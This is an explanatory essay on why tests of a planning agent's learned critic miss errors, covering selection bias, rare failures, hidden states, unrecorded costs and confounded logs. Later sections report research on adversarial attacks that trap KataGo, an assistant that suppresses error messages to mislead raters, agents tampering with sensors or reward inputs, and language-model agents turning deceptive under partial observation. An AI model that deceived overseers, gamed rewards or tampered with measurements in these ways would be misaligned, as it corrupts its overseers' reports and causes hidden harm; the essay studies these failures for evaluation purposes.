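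In this example, testing with a weak planner exposes errors that testing with a strong one misses. If the planner considers only one route, chosen at random, Critic 1's average prediction is 14 and the average realized cost is 21.3, a gap of −7.3. With two random candidates, the gap is −12.7, because the planner takes C whenever it has to choose between B and C. With all three candidates, the gap is zero, so a tester who looked only at that setting would think the critic was accurate.

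### Why pessimistic errors last longer

If Critic 1 had predicted 9 for C instead of 12, the robot would have taken C on its first trip and discovered that C's actual cost is 50. The planner favors options whose predicted costs are too low, and executing the plan exposes the error. When a prediction is too high, the planner avoids that option, so the agent gathers no data that could correct the prediction. For example, the robot could keep estimating B's cost at 20 indefinitely.

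Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect. Learners who repeat successful actions become biased against alternatives that at first seem worse than they are, especially risky or unfamiliar ones. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* shows that the bias remains even if the learner still tries such alternatives, but less often.

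Suppose a trip along some route costs 2 or 6 with equal probability, so the average is 4. The robot tries the route once. If the trip costs 6, it never returns, and its estimate stays at 6. If the trip costs 2, it makes one more trip, and its estimate becomes 2 or 4 with equal probability. The average estimate is 4.5, which is 0.5 too high. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) explains the same asymmetry in terms of rewards. The learner stops sampling options that look bad, so only the lucky estimates move back toward the truth.

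Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give a formula for the bias of such an average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\mu - \mu] = -\frac{\text{Cov}(\hat\mu, N)}{\mathbb{E}[N]}$$

Here $\hat\mu$ is the estimate, $\mu$ the true mean and $N$ the number of samples. In the example, low estimates go with more trips, so the covariance is negative (−0.75). The robot makes 1.5 trips on average, which gives a bias of +0.5.

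This can happen alongside the selection effect, which makes the chosen option's predicted cost too low. Suppose the robot estimates two such routes separately and picks the one with the lower estimate. That estimate averages 3.625, which is 0.375 too low, even though the estimate for each route is 0.5 too high on average. Shin and colleagues prove that the two effects bias estimates in opposite directions in general, and that the net bias can have either sign. A critic can therefore underestimate the cost of actions the agent takes while overestimating the cost of those it neglects.

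A neural network makes this less predictable because it doesn't store a separate estimate for each action. Training on route A may also make the prediction for B more or less accurate, even if the agent never takes B.

### Optimistic errors that stay hidden

Critic 1's prediction for C is 38 too low, but the robot never chooses C because the prediction for A is even lower. An optimistic error stays hidden as long as the planner has an alternative with a lower predicted cost.

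Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a small graph of six states, two of which are terminal. The planner knows the rewards and looks one step ahead, but the critic's values for the terminal states are inaccurate. When the planner starts on the left, it always takes the best path and receives a reward of 10. It never visits the other terminal state, whose value the critic overestimates, so the error remains. When the planner starts on the right, the same error leads it to the worse terminal state.

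In a similar example with costs, a robot can finish at dock X, where the final cost is 2, or at dock Y, where it is 20. The critic correctly predicts 2 for X but predicts 0 for Y.

| Start | Predicted total, X | True total, X | Predicted total, Y | True total, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 + 2 = 3 | 3 | 9 + 0 = 9 | 29 |
| Right | 4 + 2 = 6 | 6 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 21 |

From the left, the robot goes to X and its prediction is correct every time. From the right, it goes to Y and incurs a cost of 21 instead of 6. An agent that ignored the step costs and compared only the critic's predictions would go to Y even from the left. It would incur a cost of 29 once and could then correct the critic. When the robot starts from the left, lookahead avoids this cost but also leaves the critic's error uncorrected.

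Lin and colleagues argue that this helps explain the large value errors they measured in TD-MPC2. In their analysis, those errors also widen the gap between the planner and the learned policy, so as training continues, the planner's data cover even less of what the policy would do.

Their performance guarantee, like the one in *Plan Online, Learn Offline*, depends on the critic's largest error over all states. The guarantee is extremely loose. At a discount factor of 0.99 and a lookahead of three steps, the formula multiplies that largest error by about 1.3 million.

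As the sweep with rare large errors showed, a stronger planner can also expose an optimistic error. If one plan in 100,000 has such an error, a planner that samples ten candidates per decision has a 90% chance of never sampling one in 1,000 test decisions. If an engineer later raises the number of candidates to 10,000, the planner will choose a plan with this error in about 95 of the next 1,000 decisions.

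### Beliefs that nothing contradicts

Fudenberg and Levine (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, study games in which each player chooses the best strategy given their beliefs about their opponents. In a self-confirming equilibrium, these beliefs are correct along the path that play follows but may be wrong elsewhere, so the players never observe anything that contradicts them, however often they repeat the game. The robot with Critic 1 is in much the same position, with the environment in place of the opponents. Given its predictions, A is the best route, and its prediction for A is correct.

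Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, apply the idea to economic policy. If a false belief makes a bad policy look good, a government may adopt the policy and learn from its failure. If a false belief makes a good policy look bad, the government doesn't try it and the belief persists. In their model, the mistakes that get tried can cost more than the ones that persist when decision makers are patient. For the robot, one trip along C would add 40 to the cost, while ignoring B adds only 6 per trip, so the total loss from ignoring B becomes larger on the seventh trip.

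Experimenting helps less with errors that are further from the usual path. According to Fudenberg and Levine, patient players experiment enough to correct false beliefs about what happens one step off the path, but false beliefs about later steps can persist. Random exploration has a similar weakness. If an agent chooses among ten actions at random on 5% of its steps, it takes any particular unplanned action 0.5% of the time, and a particular pair in a row once in 40,000 attempts.

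Observing only one departure at a time can also mislead. In one of Fudenberg and Levine's examples, an international agency sets policy for two countries that normally grant monopolies to foreign investors. Occasionally one country refuses, and the investor moves everything to the other. The agency estimates that welfare is 0 without a monopoly and 3.3 with one. Its data are accurate but never include a joint refusal, in which case the investor would still invest and welfare would be 4 in each country.

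A critic can have the same problem because it predicts the cost of taking an action and then following the current policy. Suppose a robot can reach a shortcut by going through a new door and turning left, but its current policy always turns right. If the robot explores with a single step through the door and then follows its policy, it correctly observes a high cost and doesn't find the shortcut.

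### Agents that learn from another agent's experience

In the Hopper experiment by Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, the agent that never tried its own actions couldn't correct its optimistic errors. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison on 31 simulated robot and game tasks. It used DreamerV3, which trains its policy and critic on trajectories generated by a learned world model. An Active agent collected its own data. A Passive agent learned from the Active agent's complete data, and a Tandem agent received the Active agent's data in the same order but started from different random weights.

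The Passive and Tandem agents performed worse than the Active agent on many tasks. In four example tasks, the researchers compared the critic's prediction at the start of a trajectory with the discounted reward that followed. Both agents kept predicting high values for trajectories that earned little, and their errors stayed much larger than the Active agent's throughout training. Each true value came from only one trajectory, so the individual measurements are noisy. In a task where a robot arm moves an object, even the Active agent's error was larger than the true value.

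Overestimation didn't always hurt performance, and the Passive agent seemed less affected by it on a task where a four-legged robot had to run. The researchers also gave Tandem agents an exact copy of the Active agent's world model at every training step. Their performance still suffered, slightly in some tasks and considerably in others, so errors in the world model can't be the whole explanation.

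The Passive agent generally recovered the Active agent's performance when the researchers let it visit the missing states by collecting 2,000 steps of its own after every 20,000 steps of training. They got similar results, with an average of 5.67% self-generated data, by collecting only when the world model's error on new trajectories was more than 1.35 times its error on stored ones. They measured task scores and world-model error, so the improvement is only indirect evidence that the critic's overestimation fell.

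The rollouts in this study exposed the errors immediately because the researchers ran each agent's own policy. A tester with only the Active agent's recorded data might have missed them.

### Failures too rare to appear in a test

An agent may be able to reach a dangerous state but do so too rarely for a test to include it. If each episode independently ends in failure with probability $p$, the chance of $N$ episodes without a failure is

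$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

If each test episode fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $N$ episodes is about $e^{-pN}$, which equals 5% when $pN = \ln 20 \approx 3$. If $p$ were greater than $3/N$, the test would have had at least a 95% chance of containing a failure. So after $N$ episodes without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about $3/N$.

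After a thousand clean episodes, the failure probability could therefore still be as high as 0.003. If a failure costs 10,000, the test could be missing an average cost of up to 30 per episode. A critic that predicts 10, the cost of an ordinary episode, would have a measured bias of zero but a true bias of as much as −30. Reducing this limit to 1 would take about 30,000 clean episodes. If we don't know the largest possible cost of a failure, no number of clean episodes can put an upper limit on the average cost.

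Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, show that random testing can take more episodes than training. They trained agents to keep a simulated humanoid standing, and the median agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. A tester would need about 330,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, but training took fewer than 300,000. When they compared 50 versions of the agent by random testing, 36 never failed, so they couldn't tell from the results which of those was the most reliable.

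The bound also assumes that the tester sets the number of episodes in advance. An agent with a failure probability of 0.003 completes 1,000 clean episodes in about 5% of attempts, so a tester who starts again after every failure will eventually get a clean batch. The bound applies only to the conditions in the test, so 1,000 clean trips in summer give no bound on how often the robot falls on an icy ramp.

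### Resets, varied starts and exploration

With a simulator, a tester can put the agent in a chosen state, force it to take an action it would normally reject, and then let the policy continue. In the three-route example, one rollout along B and one along C would reveal both of Critic 1's errors. Larger problems have far too many possibilities to test, since ten actions per step give ten billion ten-step plans. The tester can also choose states that could never occur in practice, where an error does no harm.

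The simulator may be wrong too. In *C-MCTS*, Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues (2023) train a cost critic in a detailed simulator, then use it in a planner that searches with a simpler model. They collect training data at several levels of caution, so the data include states on both sides of the cost limit. This is a sensible way to cover dangerous states that a safe policy would avoid. But when they made a sensor seem more accurate in the simulator than it really was, the critic relied on it too much. The agent was less safe with a maximum sensor prediction error of 32.5% than with one of 11.7%.

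Varying the starting state is easier than forcing individual actions, and in the two-dock example a single start on the right reveals the error. The tester should report such starts separately, because if only 1% of test episodes begin on the right, the gap of −20 there changes the average bias by only −0.2. New starts still don't test the actions that the policy rejects, so they wouldn't reveal the saving on route B.

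Exploratory policies do try rejected actions. Recorded data can determine a policy's cost without further assumptions only if they cover every action the policy might take in every state it might reach. Without this coverage, the coverage factor in van der Laan and Kallus's theorem can become infinite. Random exploration may provide the coverage in principle, but some action sequences may be too rare to appear in a practical test. A tester would need about 120,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the two-action sequence that occurs once in 40,000.

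Chen, Shi and colleagues tried a more directed form of exploration, rewarding an agent for visiting states where an ensemble of models disagreed. Passive agents trained on this agent's data generally did better than the agent itself. But on two difficult tasks, exploration data gave much worse results than ordinary task data because many of the trajectories were barely relevant to the task. On one of these tasks, combining the task reward with an exploration reward worked better than either reward alone.

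The second half of the Active agent's data served as expert data. Agents trained only on that half did worse than agents trained on all of the data, presumably because the expert data contained fewer mistakes and recoveries.

Outside a simulator, a robot that explores by trying route C actually incurs its cost of 50. Denrell and March note a related tradeoff in protecting a learner from the hot stove effect. A learner that adapts more slowly or less precisely is less likely to reject good alternatives too soon, but more likely to persist with bad ones.

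### Disagreement among critics

Testers can also use disagreement among several critics, which Wu and colleagues used to raise cost estimates, to decide where to run rollouts first. This won't reveal an error in the estimate for route C if every critic predicts 12.

How the planner handles disagreement among the critics also matters. In Parthasarathy and colleagues' method, the planner removes an action from its search only if the critics predict too high a cost and the spread of their predictions is below a threshold. With a strict threshold of 0.1, the planner ignored most of the predictions and the agent exceeded its cost limit. With a threshold of 0.5, the agent stayed within the limit and had far fewer violations.

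The strict threshold made the agent less safe because the planner kept every action on which the critics disagreed. Suppose the limit is 25 and two critics predict 20 and 60 for an action. Their mean is 40, which is over the limit, but their standard deviation is 20, so the planner disregards the mean and keeps the action. The upper bound used by Wu and colleagues would instead make the planner more cautious when the critics disagree. With $k = 0.5$, it gives 50, even further above the limit.

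### Searching for failures

Most episodes in random testing are easy cases. Uesato and colleagues instead trained a network to predict which starting conditions would make the agent fail. The finished agent failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so they trained the network on data from earlier in the agent's training, when it failed more often. They then sampled many starting conditions and ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted chance of failure.

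For the median agent, this method found a fall after 33 episodes on average, compared with 110,000 for random testing. In a driving simulator, it found a failure after 5 episodes instead of 1,000. Replaying starts that had caused failures during training was less reliable. For one humanoid agent, none of those starts caused another failure, even though the agent could still fall.

A search that concentrates on dangerous starts finds more failures than the agent would have in normal use. To estimate the normal failure rate, Uesato and colleagues apply importance sampling to the starting conditions:

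$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,C_i$$

Here $p(x_i)$ is the probability of start $x_i$ in normal use, $q(x_i)$ is its probability in the test, and $C_i$ is 1 if the agent fails and 0 otherwise. Suppose one start in 1,000 is on a wet floor, where the robot falls 10% of the time, and it never falls elsewhere. Its true failure rate is 0.0001, and 1,000 random episodes have less than a 10% chance of containing a fall. If half of 1,000 test episodes start on a wet floor, the expected number of falls is about 50. Each fall has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0001, which equals the true rate.

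The estimate is right on average only if the test has some chance of including every start that can lead to failure in normal use. If the robot also falls on icy floors but the test never includes one, the estimate will be too low, however many episodes the tester runs. Uesato and colleagues point out that a search based on weaker agents may miss a failure that looks nothing like those agents' failures. Their failure predictor is a kind of critic, so it can also be wrong about unfamiliar states. If a search finds no failures, the $3/N$ bound doesn't apply to the unweighted result, because the test episodes aren't a random sample of normal use.

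The same method could be used to find critic errors directly, by searching for starts with the largest gap between predicted and realized costs. The worst cases would need fresh rollouts because of the selection effect. To find missed savings like the one on route B, the search would also have to include actions that the agent rejects.

### A confident critic in Go

An adversary can choose the starting state, and it can also respond throughout an episode to steer the agent into positions where the critic is wrong. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) did this to KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's neural network learns to estimate KataGo's chance of winning from games the program plays against itself, and a tree search uses these estimates to choose moves.

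Researchers trained an adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. The adversary lures KataGo into forming a large circular group of stones and then captures it. For most of such a game, KataGo typically predicts a win with over 99% confidence, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games at a search setting where KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. KataGo won only 2.7% of those games, so a prediction of 99% was about 96 percentage points too high.

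Ordinary testing would probably not have found this error. The adversary otherwise plays so poorly that it loses to amateurs. Many players had used KataGo since 2019, but the researchers didn't know of anyone who had exploited the weakness before. Positions like these were probably very rare in self-play, where neither side was trying to create them.

More search reduced the problem but didn't remove it. KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move in the games above. When it searched a million, the adversary still won 82% of 50 games. When it searched ten million, the adversary won 72%, but each move took over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. A tester who only increased KataGo's search against ordinary opponents would not have seen these losses, because whether the critical positions arise depends on how the opponent plays.

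KataGo's developers then started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original adversary eventually lost all 50 games against an updated version that used very little search. This is good evidence that a lack of relevant training data was an important cause of the vulnerability. But after further training against the updated KataGo, the adversary won 47% of 400 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, again by capturing a circular group.

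Another round of correction did not remove the weakness. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes a new version of the attack that won 65% of games at the same search setting against a December 2023 version of KataGo. KataGo's developer added positions from this attack to the training data, but another adversary, which used a larger, more oblong circular group, won 56% of its games against a May 2024 version that searched 65,536 positions per move. According to the paper, the differences in shape barely affect the best moves, and humans can handle all of these positions easily. Training on positions from one attack evidently didn't make KataGo's estimates reliable in other positions of the same kind.

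## Costs and states that the agent cannot observe

An agent can visit a state thousands of times without exposing an error in its critic if the critic cannot distinguish two situations or the agent's records omit part of the cost. More trajectories of the same kind then make the test results more precise but leave the error unchanged.

### One prediction for two situations

Suppose the delivery robot has a fault that costs 100 on 10% of trips, and its sensors give the same readings with or without the fault. The critic has to predict the same cost for both situations, a problem known as state aliasing. The best single prediction is 10.

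| | Share of trips | Predicted cost | Realized cost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 10% | 10 | 100 | −90 |
| No fault | 90% | 10 | 0 | +10 |
| All trips | 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Although the critic is perfectly calibrated, its prediction is wrong on every trip. The realized costs have a standard deviation of 30, which might make a tester suspicious, but chance alone could produce the same spread.

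The missing information can raise the robot's average cost. Suppose the robot can stop for a repair that costs 15 and prevents the loss of 100. The critic's prediction for continuing is 10, which is less than the cost of the repair, so the robot never stops. A robot that could sense the fault would stop only when it had one, at an average cost of 1.5.

If new behavior raises the fault rate to 50%, the average cost rises to 50. The critic still predicts 10, so the gap jumps from 0 to −40. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for transitions between partly hidden states that shows why. The same reasoning applies to costs:

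$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_u p^\pi(u \mid s)\, V^\pi(s,u)$$

Here $s$ is the part of the state that the robot observes, $u$ is the hidden part, and $p^\pi(u \mid s)$ is the probability of $u$ given $s$ under the policy $\pi$. A fault costs 100 under both policies, but its weight in the average cost rises from 0.1 to 0.5.

This matters most for a planner, because its choices can change how often each hidden state occurs. Suppose driving fast lowers the ordinary cost of a trip from 20 to 15 but causes the higher fault rate, and the fault's cost is incurred after the lookahead ends. The robot's sensor readings at that point don't depend on how fast it drove, so the critic adds the same amount to both plans.

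| | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted, critic trained on slow trips | 20 + 10 = 30 | 15 + 10 = 25 |
| Predicted, critic trained on fast trips | 20 + 50 = 70 | 15 + 50 = 65 |
| True cost | 30 | 65 |

The planner switches to driving fast, and the first batch of rollouts shows a gap of −40. Retraining the critic on those trips brings the measured bias back to zero, but the planner still chooses to drive fast, and the cost per trip is now 35 higher than before.

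Adding the robot's recent speed to the critic's input would fix this ranking, because the critic could then predict 10 after a slow trip and 50 after a fast one. Collecting more data without changing the input would not fix it. Giving the critic a memory of past observations and actions helps whenever they contain information about the hidden condition or its cause.

### Costs that nobody records

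The fault's cost of 100 at least appears in the realized cost. Other costs never do. If the true cost of a trajectory is

$$C_{\text{true}} = C_{\text{recorded}} + C_{\text{unrecorded}}$$

then a test of the critic's prediction $V$ measures

$$V - C_{\text{recorded}} = (V - C_{\text{true}}) + C_{\text{unrecorded}}$$

Suppose the critic predicts a cost of 5 and the recorded cost is 5, but the robot also scrapes some boxes without being able to sense it, causing damage that should count as another 20. The true cost is 25, so the true bias is −20, but the measured bias is zero. A tester can capture the costs that a truncated rollout leaves out by running more steps, but that doesn't help here because the extra steps add only more recorded cost.

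Calibration tables, Bellman errors and planning sweeps all use the recorded cost too, so the critic can pass them all. If every plan had the same unrecorded cost, the planner would still rank the plans correctly. But suppose another path through the storeroom has a recorded cost of 8 and damages nothing. The planner takes the path with a recorded cost of 5, and its true cost is 17 higher.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) describes a small experiment that produced two policies with the same recorded score but different true rewards. An agent trained only on a proxy reward learned to cover dirt and delivered none of it, earning a proxy reward of 23 and a true reward of 0. An agent trained with an added constraint covered nothing and also earned a proxy reward of 23, but its true reward was 2 out of a possible 4. A critic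 that predicted 23 would have had no measurable bias for either agent.

### One perception module for both the cost and the critic

LeCun's proposed architecture is especially prone to this problem because it computes the intrinsic cost from the state that the agent's perception module infers. Suppose the cost function assigns a cost of 20 to an overheated joint, but the inferred state omits one joint's temperature. When that joint overheats, the intrinsic cost is zero, and the critic learns to predict zero. The prediction and the cost agree on every trip, so the test doesn't even show the large spread that the hidden fault produced.

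Making the intrinsic cost unchangeable, as LeCun proposes, doesn't prevent this. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with a reward function from tampering with its input. In one example, an agent earns reward for each diamond that appears in a goal area, and it can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens, so that the reward function works as designed but on false information.

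One of their solutions is to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest image. In the diamond example, the agent saw the real positions before it covered the lens, and it can clear the lens later. A model trained to predict future images can therefore make better predictions by keeping track of the real diamonds. But a belief can't contain more information than the observations and actions it is based on. If the robot's observations give no clue to the joint's temperature, a cost computed from its beliefs can't depend on that temperature.

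Sharing observations between the agent and the reward function can discourage tampering. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent loses useful information if it covers a camera it needs to act. If the reward function has a separate camera, the agent can cover that one and still see where it is going. A separate cost sensor makes the critic easier to test, but the sensor may also be easier for the agent to tamper with.

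### How optimization moves harm out of view

Training lowers the recorded cost, but it can do so by reducing harm or by moving harm to where nobody records it. The recorded cost alone doesn't show which happened.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which raters compare pairs of trajectories and a trainer infers the reward from their choices. The raters see only part of what happened, so they judge each trajectory by the return they expect given what they saw. Training then maximizes this apparent return.

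In the paper's main example, an AI assistant installs software and can suppress error messages. Suppose a visible failure costs the user 10, a hidden failure costs 12 because the user doesn't know about it, and skipping the installation costs 2. A rater who sees no message thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and an 80% chance that the assistant skipped the installation. The apparent cost is 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 2 = 4, which is less than 10, so hiding a failure scores better than showing it. This holds whenever the rater thinks a hidden failure is less than 80% likely. A critic trained on these ratings would predict 4 after a hidden failure, and new ratings from the same people would match that prediction.

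The rater's mistake resembles the critic's mistake about the fault rate. An estimate of 20% may have been reasonable before training, but afterward nearly every missing message could mean a hidden failure. Lang and colleagues point out that a perfectly rational rater who knew the exact policy would make no error on average.

They also prove a more general result for cases where each state always produces the same observation. If the policy that looks best to raters does not have the highest real return, then compared with the policy that does, it must make raters overestimate its return more, give up real return to make them underestimate it less, or both. For example, an assistant gives up real return when it produces long logs nobody wants just to prove that it did the work.

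If the trainer knows what raters believe when they see each observation, it can account for those beliefs. In small experiments with simulated raters, doing so led to the optimal policy in three of four cases where ordinary training failed. In the fourth, the feedback didn't contain enough information. A successful installation looks the same to raters whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so even unlimited comparisons can't determine a separate value for each case.

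Later experiments found the same incentive in language-model agents. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026), raters didn't see the agents' full history of actions. Some models were already deceptive before further training, and training for task success pushed the deception rate to nearly 100% on all three tasks. The paper's training method brought the rate close to zero. The researchers could measure deception because they had information that the raters lacked. Testing a critic only against the raters' scores would not have revealed the deception.

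An agent can also earn an internal reward without doing the task. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) gave simulated agents three needs and rewarded them for reducing the sum of the squared needs. Each need started at 0.5, so this reward could total at most 0.75 per episode. Some agents had an action that reset all their needs without affecting the world. These agents learned to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal in only 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without the reset, yet they collected an internal reward of 0.71 to 0.74. The internal reward alone would not have revealed this failure, but Metoyer also recorded success at the task.

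Tampering was not the best strategy. On all 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, some policy that solved the task earned more total reward than any policy that didn't. The agents' behavior stayed close to random, and in one setting they used the reset on 6% of steps, less than the 14% expected by chance. The training algorithm failed to learn the task when an easy source of reward was available. A penalty of 0.1 per reset restored success in all 20 runs of one setting, while a penalty of 0.01 led to success in only 3. To add such a penalty, the designer must know which action does the tampering.

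*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) reports a similar collapse for internal rewards selected by an automated search, from 20 successful runs out of 20 to 4 out of 20. Evidence that language models rewrite their own rewards is weaker. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews an experiment by Denison and colleagues (2024), in which models were trained on increasingly exploitable tasks and then rewrote their own rewards in under 1% of cases, but cautions that such a training sequence may not arise naturally.

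### When the log leaves out the reason for an action

Data recorded under another policy can mislead a tester even when it includes every cost. Suppose dispatchers choose the robot's route and can see whether the ramp is wet, but the log doesn't record this. The ramp costs 2 when dry and 32 when wet, and it is wet half the time. Dispatchers use it on two-thirds of dry trips and one-third of wet ones. The logged ramp trips are therefore mostly dry and cost 12 on average, but a robot that always took the ramp would incur an average cost of 17. If the courtyard costs 14.5 in any weather, a tester who relied on the log would wrongly prefer the ramp.

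The weather here is an unobserved confounder, an unrecorded variable that affects both the actions and their outcomes. More logs from the same dispatchers would still give a figure of 12. Running the new policy would reveal the true cost, because the weather would no longer affect which trips use the ramp.

If running the policy is too dangerous, a tester can calculate how wrong the estimate might be. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, limit how much the hidden variable can change the odds of an action:

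$$\frac{\pi_b(a \mid s,u)\,/\,\pi_b(a' \mid s,u)}{\pi_b(a \mid s,u')\,/\,\pi_b(a' \mid s,u')} \le \Gamma$$

Here $\pi_b$ is the behavior policy, $a$ and $a'$ are two actions, and $u$ and $u'$ are two values of the hidden variable. The dispatchers' odds of choosing the ramp are 2 to 1 when it is dry and 1 to 2 when it is wet, so $\Gamma$ must be at least 4. For each value of $\Gamma$, we can find the lowest and highest average cost of always taking the ramp that would fit the log:

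| Assumed limit $\Gamma$ | Lowest possible cost | Highest possible cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no confounding) | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 10 | 14.5 |
| 4 | 8.7 | 17 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 19.5 |

The half of trips that used the ramp cost 12 on average, but the cost of the other half, had they used it, is unknown. With $\Gamma = 4$, the ramp could have been wet for up to two-thirds of those trips. At that limit, those trips would have cost 22 on average, and the average over all trips would be 17.

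The ramp is certain to beat the courtyard only if $\Gamma$ is below 2. This threshold, which statisticians call the design sensitivity, is how strong the confounding would have to be to change the conclusion. The tester can't determine from the log how strong the confounding actually is. Namkoong and colleagues recommend asking the people who made the decisions, such as the doctors in a hospital.

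*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises trusting an estimate when the range is narrow and collecting more informative data when it is wide. This is good advice only if the assumed limit is realistic. In the example, the range for $\Gamma = 2$ excludes the true cost of 17.

The value of $\Gamma$ also depends on the model. Kallus and Zhou compare the odds of an action given the hidden variable with the odds when that variable is unknown. The dispatchers choose the ramp half the time overall, so $\Gamma$ is 2 under this definition instead of 4. Using one paper's value in the other's formula could give a range that is much too narrow or too wide.

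Confounding is far worse when it affects every decision. Namkoong and colleagues give an example in which a hidden condition determines whether an episode succeeds, and the actions have no effect. Suppose half of all episodes succeed and $\Gamma$ is only 1.5. About 88% of episodes that take the same favored action at all ten steps succeed, so always taking that action seems to raise the success rate from 50% to 88%. With twenty steps, the apparent success rate is 98%. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), bounds of this kind become uninformative at $\Gamma$ near 1.5 when every decision is confounded.

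The problem is easier if only one decision depends on missing information. Namkoong and colleagues simulated sepsis patients whose doctors based the first antibiotic decision partly on unrecorded conditions and then followed standard procedures. The simulated confounding had a strength of 5, and their method could show that early antibiotics were better for any assumed strength up to 5.6. A simpler bound could show this only up to 1.75. In a simulation of treatments for autistic children, which had no confounding, the limits were 2.78 for their method and 1.32 for the simpler bound.

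The possible bias also depends on how the system responds to disturbances. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) finds that, in a simple linear model, this bias grows at most in proportion to the number of steps when the system is stable but can grow exponentially when it is unstable. Task length was a bigger problem there than the strength of the confounding.

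Some bounds don't assume any limit on the hidden variable's influence. If we know only that the ramp costs between 0 and 40, the average cost of always taking it lies between 6 and 26. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) develops bounds of this kind for sequences of decisions, but notes that the classic ones can be very conservative.

None of these ranges accounts for costs missing from the log. Kallus and Zhou assume that the reward depends only on the observed state, and *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) also assumes that it depends only on observed quantities. Kallus and Zhou also assume that past actions don't influence the hidden variable, which excludes the robot whose speed causes faults. They recommend using their bounds to decide what to investigate next, including whether to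 run a randomized trial, but not to replace one.

### What the remedies must assume

In a simulator, a tester can read the state that the robot can't sense. The tester can then compare predicted and realized costs separately for trips with and without a fault, and include damage that the robot doesn't notice. The simulator must contain the hidden variable, assign it the right cost, and change its frequency correctly when the policy changes. If the simulated fault rate stays at 10% at every speed, the fast policy appears to cost 25, which matches the prediction of the critic trained on slow trips, so the test misses the gap of −40.

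Outside a simulator, the tester can add a second measurement, such as a ceiling camera that records damage to boxes. It can be imprecise, because random errors average out over many trips, but it must not miss the same events as the first sensor. If two sensors each miss 10% of collisions, 1% of collisions escape both when the misses are independent, but 10% do when darkness causes all the misses.

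The agent must also be unable to manipulate both measurements. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces datasets in which several measurements can be wrong together. In one, short programs may remove a diamond from a virtual vault, and three checks test for its shine, hardness and name. A program can steal the diamond, leave a hard rock in its place and alter the other two checks. In the harder part of the training data, all three checks are positive in half of the cases, and the diamond is missing in a fifth of those positive cases. The researchers chose these proportions, so they aren't estimates of how often tampering happens in practice. The dataset does show that agreement among measurements can be weak evidence.

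Roger and colleagues also provide trusted examples, in which people understand the actions well enough to rule out tampering. A detector can learn from these examples, but it must then work on actions that people don't understand. The methods that Roger and colleagues tested beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but left considerable room for improvement.

A tester can also inspect a random sample of trips afterward. Lang and colleagues mention a similar combination of expensive full observations and cheap partial ones. Suppose the critic predicts a cost of 5 per trip, and 10,000 trips have an average recorded cost of 5. Inspectors then examine 200 of those trips for damage that the recorded cost omits. If one trip in ten causes damage worth 200, they will find an average of about 20 in damage per trip. Adding this to the recorded cost gives an estimate of 25, with a 95% interval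 from about 17 to 33. Inspecting 2% of the trips is therefore enough to show that the critic's prediction is too low.

This works only if the damage is visible by the time of the inspection and the inspectors can tell which trip caused it. If half of the damage appears only after the inspection, the estimate falls to 15. The inspectors also need to know roughly when the damage happened to discount its cost correctly. Inspecting only the trips that prompted complaints would probably exaggerate the average damage per trip and miss any damage that nobody noticed.

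The agent also must not be able to affect which trips the inspectors choose or what they find. If the trainer adds the inspection results to the cost, training will favor behavior whose damage appears after the inspection or goes undetected. Testers therefore need to keep some inspections out of training and vary what the inspectors look for.
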